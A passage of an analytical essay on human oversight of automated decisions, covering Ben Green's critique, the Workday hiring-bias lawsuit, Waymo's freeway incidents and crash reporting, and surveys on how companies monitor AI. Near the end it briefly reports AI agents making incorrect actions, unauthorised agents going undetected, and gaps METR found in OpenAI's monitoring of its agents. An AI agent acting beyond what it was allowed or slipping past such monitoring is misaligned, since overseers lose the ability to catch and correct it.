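In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, others told officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" human review. Green found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

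He also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets software companies and senior officials blame the junior employee who approved the result. New York's law has a similar flaw, because an employer that says people make the decision may avoid having its software audited.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. Green does not want to ban algorithms or abandon human oversight. He wrote about governments, but he says much of his analysis applies to other organisations too.

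People do better at review under some conditions than others, which partly answers Green. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, for example, refused more unsafe requests when the prompt showed the context. Lawmakers could therefore require better conditions for review instead of giving up on it. Green could accept this, since he wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works. That leaves the question of who has to provide the evidence. Green is right to put that burden on the organisation that wants to use the software, because it has the data and can test the oversight before anyone is harmed.

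Reviewers may also be worth having even if they miss most errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can serve other purposes, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity or taking responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which of these purposes a person is there to serve. A rejected applicant might value talking to a recruiter who can reopen the case, but that recruiter wouldn't help applicants who never ask.

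A more serious problem for Green's proposal is that institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. Local Law 144 relied on independent auditors and a public agency, and the agency missed most of the potential violations that the Comptroller found. Green's system would be harder to evade, because a government agency would need approval before it could start using an algorithm. But it would be hard to extend to private employers, which don't answer to voters and far outnumber government agencies. Workday alone has more than 11,500 customers. A regulator could approve each product once, but that wouldn't show how each customer uses it.

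Waiting for approval can also do harm when the software is better than the people it would assist. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. If an agency's current decisions are biased, they continue while it waits. This is a good reason to keep the approval process quick, but an agency can't use this argument without evidence that its software is better.

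### Suing under older laws

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, and he says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. He became suspicious when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* in Financial Express.

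An email at that hour suggests that software sent it, but not that the software discriminated. The number of rejections doesn't prove discrimination either. If each application had a 3% chance of leading to an interview, about one person in 20 would get no interviews from 100 applications. Someone has to compare the results of many applicants to find out whether the software treats older or Black applicants worse, and Workday and its customers have those data.

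Mobley could sue without a new AI law because his case relies mainly on federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, the oldest of which dates from 1964. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. In July 2024 she also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts no duty on the companies that make the tools.

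In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she allowed most of the additional claims under California law, including one that the software screens people out for things like employment gaps, which illness or disability can cause (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

The applicants asked in September 2026 to sue on behalf of everyone affected, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they also argued that Workday used the same basic screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that technology discriminates.

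Workday denies this. On 10 November it asked Lin to refuse the request and to break up the group of 15,000, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). It argues that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools evaluated most of the applications. It also says its tools consider only qualifications and it tests them for bias. The case covers three features. One compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement, and Workday says most customers have never used it. Another rates how well an application fits the job. The third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy, and it may well fall outside New York's audit requirement because those people haven't applied for the new job.

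Workday's argument applies to any attempt to find small biases by pooling employers' data. If the employers used the tool in very different ways, a gap in the combined data might have come from their choices rather than from the tool. A court could deal with this by comparing employers that used the same feature with the same settings, but it would need detailed records from each.

Older laws can work quickly when the discrimination is crude. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination laws. The EEOC had accused it of using software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the complaint, one applicant was rejected, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. This was essentially the experiment Gaebler and colleagues ran, but with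 a single application. A test that small can reveal a fixed age limit, but not a tool that slightly lowers the scores of thousands of people.

Experts think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know that employers use it, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. Even a lawsuit may not reveal whether an employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases that show an employer can win without the court deciding that question.

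Government agencies can also stop enforcing a law that has not been repealed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private individuals can still bring disparate impact claims, so cases like Mobley's have become more important.

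Lin plans to hear arguments in March 2027 about whether the applicants can sue as a class, more than four years after Mobley filed the case. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. If Lin also breaks up the age group, its 15,000 members could still sue separately, but each would have to pay for the statistical evidence they hoped to share.

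## Driverless cars, and the view that slow adoption makes risks easier to see

California's regulators acted much faster on driverless cars than the courts have on Workday's hiring software. The cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, and the state banned them from its freeways within six weeks of the first incident that autumn. This is some support for the view that slow adoption of AI gives society time to notice and fix problems.

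In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for this view. They consider AI important and call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both changed almost everything, but over decades, and people stayed in charge of them.

### Why adoption might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Narayanan's slide presentation on the same work, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. A language model is the invention and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and people may later expect software tailored to each of them. A breakthrough can speed up invention without doing much to help people use the products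 well. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, for instance, gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and organisations' own caution will keep adoption decades behind what AI can do. They also point out that software can do well in tests and badly in use. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. However, this example is also evidence against slow adoption, because hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool when the researchers published their results.

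If adoption does take decades, early failures will harm relatively few people, and regulators, courts and insurers can respond before most organisations depend on the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and resilience their general approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from failures, whichever ones occur, as when a hospital can still treat patients after its software fails. The alternative is to prevent disasters by restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, but then everyone would depend on those companies' defences. Resilience is also useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so governments can invest in it without knowing which will happen.

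OpenAI's case for releasing AI step by step also relies on learning from use. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that gradual release lets people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, and governments write rules, while the stakes are fairly low. If developers kept their systems secret until they were very powerful, society would have to adjust all at once. OpenAI had already released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it looked for signs of misuse. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since it earns money from the systems it releases. Small steps can also come quickly, and a company that released a slightly better model every month could leave people little time to learn from each one.

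### What critics say

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Interest in the thesis rose after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers persuaded by the launch might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, rapid progress since then doesn't refute it. Rapid adoption in dangerous work would be much stronger evidence against it.

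The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that such adoption has already begun, because professionals such as doctors use chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. The Census supplement gives this some support, since it found workers using AI at firms that had never adopted it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), which makes some of the same points with newer evidence, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence of how fast hospitals or insurers adopt AI.

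Unlike Jedlička, who expects people to resist gradual disempowerment, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on organisations being slow to adopt AI. But slow adoption helps only if somebody learns about the failures. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI is already causing. Their argument is therefore not a reason to go without rules like those for driverless cars.

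### What companies must report about crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo is a good test of the view that slow adoption makes risks easier to see, because software drives the cars and nobody inside can take over.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to named manufacturers and operators, and cover crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. In the table below, driver assistance means software that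 steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

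The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news report or a customer. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Enforcement matters because a company may leave the worst details out of its crash reports. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

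Companies used to have one day, rather than five, to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash involving automated driving, however minor. NHTSA explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about serious crashes. It now estimates that reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The four extra days are unlikely to hide much, especially compared with the years it took outsiders to find the rise in UnitedHealth's denials. NHTSA has asked to extend the reporting programme for three more years, and Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that compulsory reporting is still essential.

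A bigger gap is that a "crash" requires a physical impact. If a driverless car speeds through a construction zone and narrowly misses a worker, the company doesn't have to report it under these rules. NHTSA can still investigate if it learns of the incident some other way.

### A year on the freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025, sixteen years after Google started the project. A Waymo engineering director pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Problems with both followed in 2026. The table draws mainly on Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring, and on later recall documents for the autumn.

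| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee starts reviewing these incidents, and then restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
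| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Its cars start returning to freeways after a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
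| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), two incidents in early November prompted the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the ban on 11 November but didn't announce it until 17 November.

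However, the ban came exactly seven months after the first Phoenix incident. Waymo had noticed the problem quickly, and in May its committee met the day after the incidents. But its fix failed within about five months of the cars' return to freeways. The DMV complained that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the three cars on 9 November entered closed lanes just days after another software change.

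In these recalls, Waymo can change the software or restrict where the cars drive without calling them into a garage. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each of the November recalls appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One deals with police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update before it filed the recall. The other deals with closed freeway lanes and had no permanent fix at the end of November, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways.

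The same thing happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The school district could see that the cars were still passing its buses even though it had no access to Waymo's software.

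### What a slow rollout gains

Waymo's gradual expansion limited how many people its mistakes could endanger, but rare problems take longer to show up in a small fleet. Suppose each car enters a closed lane once in 20,000 days of driving, and that people recognise the pattern after five incidents and then need 30 days to get the cars off the road.

| Fleet | Time between incidents | Time until people see the pattern | Further incidents in 30 days | Total |
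|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 cars | 5 days | 25 days | 6 | 11 |
| 400 cars | 50 days | 250 days | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The smaller fleet causes about half as many incidents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the danger goes unrecognised for ten times as long. A slow rollout reduces the harm here because fewer incidents happen between recognition and response, but five incidents must still happen before people recognise the danger.

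If nobody can tell that an incident has happened, the count never reaches five. Usually nobody can tell when software wrongly rejects a good applicant. In such cases, slow adoption would postpone some of the harm but wouldn't help anyone discover the problem.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo says its cars are in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), an article in Fortune.

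An earlier Waymo study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. The researchers divided the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA by the miles its cars had driven. They estimated the human rate from police records and estimates of miles driven. They then adjusted the human rate for where Waymo's cars usually drive, because a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb, and for minor injuries that people never report to the police.

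The main result is probably too large for errors in these adjustments to explain. If the researchers had overestimated the human injury rate by half, and the true figure was 67 crashes instead of 100, Waymo's 18 would still be 73% fewer. However, Waymo did the comparison itself. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. There is also much less evidence about deaths. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

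An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because more of them were on the road. The total number of crashes matters too, because it determines how much work they create for police and hospitals.

Neither figure includes the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 because, according to Waymo, they caused no collisions or injuries. Driverless cars can also do harm without crashing. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, one Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a pattern of cars interfering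 with police and other emergency workers, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reported.

We also don't know how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so we can't say whether Waymo's cars do so more often. If its cars were as much safer than human drivers on freeways as the overall figures suggest, a ban could increase injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But the DMV had good reason to act without waiting for that comparison, because the same mistake had recurred after a fix and a single collision could have killed several construction workers.

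### Could office decisions be as easy to check?

People outside the company could see Waymo's failures because they happened on public roads. A police officer doesn't need company records or AI expertise to know that a car shouldn't be driving between the cones. But nobody outside a company can watch its software reject a job applicant. A regulator could partly test that software by sending the employer pairs of applications that differ only in age or race. For health insurance, it would need doctors to re-examine real denials, because it can't send a fictitious patient to a nursing home.

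A driverless car's mistakes are also easier to trace because it has no driver. When a Waymo car enters a closed lane, the mistake is clearly the company's. But when a recruiter rejects someone whom software ranked 200th, the employer can say the recruiter decided, and the software company can say it only gave advice. Human review can therefore make failures harder to trace, even when it prevents some of them. The crash-reporting rules have a similar weakness, since companies don't have to report many minor crashes if a human driver shared the driving with the software.

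Crashes are easier to report than bad decisions because a company knows when a crash has happened, whereas an employer seldom knows that a rejection was wrong. The employer could still report overall figures, such as how many applicants its software ranked, how often recruiters departed from the ranking and what share of deliberately planted errors they caught. A regulator could then compare companies and look for sudden changes, as the Senate subcommittee recommended for insurers' denial rates.

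The closed-lane incidents, however, became public mainly because people saw them and California took action, not because of compulsory crash reporting. Voluntary reporting is a weak substitute, since companies can decline to take part. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating driverless cars and making them more transparent, but withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

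California could act quickly because Waymo needs a permit to operate there. The DMV restricted the permit and said it would lift the restriction only when Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem. Employers in New York City don't need a permit to use hiring software, so the city has no permit to restrict. Once the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act take effect, authorities will be able to order companies to withdraw hiring tools that break the rules. Governments could create similar powers for insurance more easily, because insurers already need licences.

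States could lose some of their power to stop driverless cars. In July 2026 the US transport secretary asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, along with compulsory safety management systems and national data-sharing. National data could reveal patterns that no single state would see. But if the programme prevented states from restricting the cars, a regulator like California's might have to wait for the federal government to act.

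A human baseline may be the hardest of these conditions to create later. Police were counting crashes long before Waymo existed, so researchers could compare its cars with human drivers. Most employers never measured how often their recruiters rejected good applicants. They could still do so by having some recruiters work without the software and comparing their hires' performance with that of other recruiters' hires. That comparison would miss good applicants whom both groups reject, unless the employer also interviewed a random sample of the applicants both groups rejected. This is easiest while some recruiters still work without the software, and slow adoption gives employers more time to do it.

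## What is known about how companies monitor AI-assisted decisions

Unlike Waymo's mistakes on the road, a wrongly refused claim can usually be discovered only by the company that refused it, and only if that company keeps the right records. Most large companies say they have an AI policy, but there is much less evidence that anyone checks AI-assisted decisions.

### What adequate monitoring would involve

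A company that wants to know how well its staff and software make decisions together needs six things:

1. An inventory of every system that ranks options, recommends one or acts, including features inside software it bought for another purpose and tools that employees adopted on their own.
2. A record of what the software recommended in each case and what the person did with it.
3. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that people change or reject.
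4. Seeded errors, to measure the detection rate.
5. Follow-up of outcomes, including a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about.
6. Someone with the authority to stop the system, whose own targets don't depend on keeping it running.

The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. A low rate can reflect either good software or careless reviewers, and the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has the same ambiguity. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI is often wrong. The software company SAS commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, who most often said they overrode AI because it hadn't explained its answer well enough. They gave this reason more than twice as often as the answer being wrong, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026).

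The consultancy Deloitte advises companies to log every disagreement between people and AI. That's useful, but a company that logs only disagreements will miss the cases that harm people, in which the software was wrong and the reviewer agreed with it.

### An example of a decision log

Suppose a bank uses software to recommend whether to refund customers who say a fraudster tricked them into sending money. An employee makes the final decision, and the bank logs each case:

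| Case | Software recommended | Reviewer decided | Time spent | Reviewer's reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | Refund | 1 minute | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Refuse | Refuse | 2 minutes | None | Customer complained and the bank paid |
| 3 | Refuse | Refund | 11 minutes | Police report supports the customer | Nothing |
| 4 (planted error) | Refuse | Refuse | 1 minute | None | Bank removed the case before sending a letter |

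Single cases like these reveal little, but the totals can reveal a lot. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals a quarter, and the bank plants another 50 wrong ones:

| | January to March | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals that reviewers overrode | 120 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The number of overrides fell by two-thirds, and the results for the planted errors suggest that the software improved but reviewers also became less careful. If every override was correct and reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, the software wrongly recommended about 200 refusals in the first quarter (120 ÷ 0.6) and 100 in the last (40 ÷ 0.4). Reviewers missed 80 of these in the first quarter and 60 in the last. Fewer customers were therefore wrongly refused by the end of the year, but another 20 would have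 got their money back in the last quarter if reviewers had stayed as careful as they were in the first.

The bank should test this conclusion before acting on it. With only 50 planted errors a quarter, a change as large as 30 to 20 would happen by chance about one time in 20, even if the reviewers were just as alert. The bank could ask experienced staff to re-examine 200 of the refusals it actually sent out in each quarter. If the estimates are right, the staff should find about 18 wrong refusals from the first quarter and 12 or 13 from the last.

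The same sample could show which customers the errors affect most. Suppose 60 of the 200 customers in the last quarter's sample are over 70, and the bank wrongly refused eight of them, compared with five of the other 140. No reviewer would notice that pattern from their own cases. The bank might not notice it from complaints either if older customers are less likely to complain.

One flaw in this log is that reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree, as with RealPage's pricing software, so those in a hurry will soon learn that agreeing takes less work. The bank could fix this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. It would still have a reason not to keep such a log, because a customer's lawyer could use the 60 wrong refusals as evidence.

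### What companies report about their own monitoring

Most of the recent evidence comes from surveys of managers and professionals. In a widely reported result from a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 47% of AI decision-makers said they knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). EY (2026) presented the results as a sign that companies' controls aren't keeping pace with their use of AI.

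The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion. Even if they were a random sample of such people, the true share of companies that skipped a review could plausibly be from 40% to 54%. That share counts a company that skipped one review to meet a deadline the same as a company that skips reviews every month. In the survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

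Other surveys suggest that many companies lack a complete inventory. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), American technology leaders reported that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. Veeam, a data protection company, commissioned a survey of 1,000 decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 67% of their organisations, employees were creating automated AI workflows that the IT department couldn't fully track, according to ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension*. That figure may overstate the problem, because a single untracked workflow would be enough for a "yes".

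Fewer companies report human review than the near-universal policies might suggest. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy workers, polled more than 3,400 of them. 36% said people approve most AI actions in advance, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% didn't know. Another ISACA release gives 40% for advance approval, possibly for a different group of respondents.

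People can approve AI-assisted decisions without checking them carefully. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, 45% believed their people were using AI output without checking it. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), based on research with the trade publication CIO.com, found that 92% of IT leaders were highly confident they could override AI, but only 23% were completely confident that their staff understood its limits. The power to override AI is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell when it is wrong. PwC also found that companies often apply human oversight to routine, low-risk decisions but scrutinise decisions that need judgement less consistently.

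EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders whose organisations use AI agents, and 99% reported a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes errors that the organisation blocked before they did any harm, and EY didn't ask how serious the problems were. An organisation that recorded no near misses all year might not have been looking for them.

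EY found that 6% of the organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among organisations that reported incorrect actions by agents, 77% of this better-equipped group had stopped all of them before they took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. However, organisations can count only the errors they know about, so one with poor monitoring could honestly report that it had stopped every error even if it had missed some. The better-equipped organisations were also more willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval (54%, compared with 33%). That may be reasonable if their monitoring works, but EY says its survey doesn't assess whether it does.

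Confluent, which sells data streaming software, surveyed 200 British business leaders. According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% said they used AI to make most of their decisions, 27% used it for hiring and firing, and 70% said they second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed with them. The last figure could indicate automation bias, but reconsidering a decision after hearing a second opinion may also be sensible. The 62% is hard to reconcile with the light use of AI that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. Perhaps Confluent's respondents counted any decision they had asked a chatbot about.

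### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys give very different pictures of what looks like the same thing:

| Subject | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 98% have a formal AI governance policy (Neely, on EY's survey) | 38% have comprehensive AI policies (ISACA) |
| Human oversight | 62% say capable human judgement covers most or all of their agents (EY) | 36% say people approve most AI actions in advance (ISACA) |
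| Stopping a system | 65% can halt an agent immediately (EY) | 32% could halt an AI system within an hour, and 56% don't know how long it would take (ISACA) |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A two-page policy can be formal without being comprehensive, and an agent can be subject to human judgement without anyone approving its actions in advance. The surveys also covered different companies and different kinds of respondents. EY surveyed senior leaders, while ISACA mostly surveyed people who audit and secure the systems. An executive may assume that somebody could switch off an agent, while a security engineer may know that nobody has ever tried. Where the two groups disagree about practical details, ISACA's respondents are probably more reliable.

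There is a similar gap on boards of directors. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by IBM, of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Middle East. Of these executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who was responsible for harm done by AI agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. In ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what’s really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026), only 38% of professionals were confident that their board understood the risks of AI.

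Surveys of senior people also don't always agree on how many companies manage AI risk formally. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. According to TechRadar's *'86% report improved productivity'*, the insurance broker Gallagher found that 43% of organisations had no structured process for managing AI risk, implying that 57% had one. But in an infographic from its 2026 AI risk survey, Gallagher (2026) put the share of AI users with risk management processes at only 46%. Gallagher reported separately that 93% of businesses in the same survey felt they understood AI's risks well.

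The sponsors have a commercial interest in these results. EY, PwC and Deloitte sell advice on AI governance, ISACA sells AI credentials, Gallagher arranges insurance, and IBM and SAS sell software. Almost all of Confluent's respondents said they would trust AI more if it used real-time data, which Confluent's products supply. A sponsor can get a helpful answer without falsifying anything. For example, 87% of the decision-makers at large companies agreed that their organisation needed a better way to control AI, but few managers would claim their controls couldn't be improved.

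Respondents also have reasons to make their companies look good, so their specific admissions are more credible than their reassurances. An executive gains little by telling EY that the company broke its own rules. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, around three-quarters of respondents were confident in how they carried out individual governance tasks, but only 5% said coordination and accountability were defined from the start of an AI project to its end (Help Net Security, *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*, 2026).

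EY (2025) came closer to testing what executives know by asking 975 of them to identify suitable controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% of the executives chose correctly, and only 11% of chief risk officers did. EY decided which answers were correct, so some executives who were marked wrong may have disagreed with EY about the best control. The result is still a reason to doubt executives who rate their own controls highly.

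### Regulators, company filings and decision records

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 British financial firms about AI. Companies are likely to answer a regulator more carefully than a pollster, because a regulator can punish them for misleading it. Only 2% of the firms' uses of AI made decisions with full autonomy, and 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because outside suppliers had built some of it, so the people accountable for it may not know enough to recognise a bad recommendation.

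Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms for its 2024 report *Beware the gap*. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that covered consumer fairness or bias, and at some firms governance had fallen behind the use of AI. ASIC could compare the firms' practices with their written rules, which a survey can't do. The review is small and predates most AI agents, but it supports the claim that oversight can lag even in a heavily regulated industry.

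The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring financial firms' use of AI and lacked comparable data. If each bank defines an AI system differently, a regulator can't add up their inventories to measure AI use across the industry, and it would struggle to find small harms that appear only in pooled data.

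Company filings show that large companies are aware of AI's risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Investors can sue over misleading filings, so companies have a reason to mention what might go wrong. But a company can warn that biased software might damage its reputation without saying whether it has ever tested for bias. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of directors and executives, 45% said AI was not on the board's agenda, and 14% said the board discussed it at every meeting.

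The most informative studies use records of actual decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examines 15 companies that used a computer-scored test to help choose workers for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could override the test by hiring someone with a lower score, and those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. The companies would have been wrong to treat frequent overrides as a sign of good human judgement, and they could find this out only by linking each hiring decision to how long the worker stayed.

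A child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence in the other direction. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with help from software that scores the risk. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The fault had the effect of a large set of deliberately seeded errors, but in real cases with real consequences. Staff also had their own information about each call, and recruiters or claims reviewers may not have similar information about their cases.

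Outside experts with access to a company's systems can also find problems that a survey would miss. In October 2026 the research group METR reported that it had tested how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and had found gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring coverage.

### Companies that found the problem themselves

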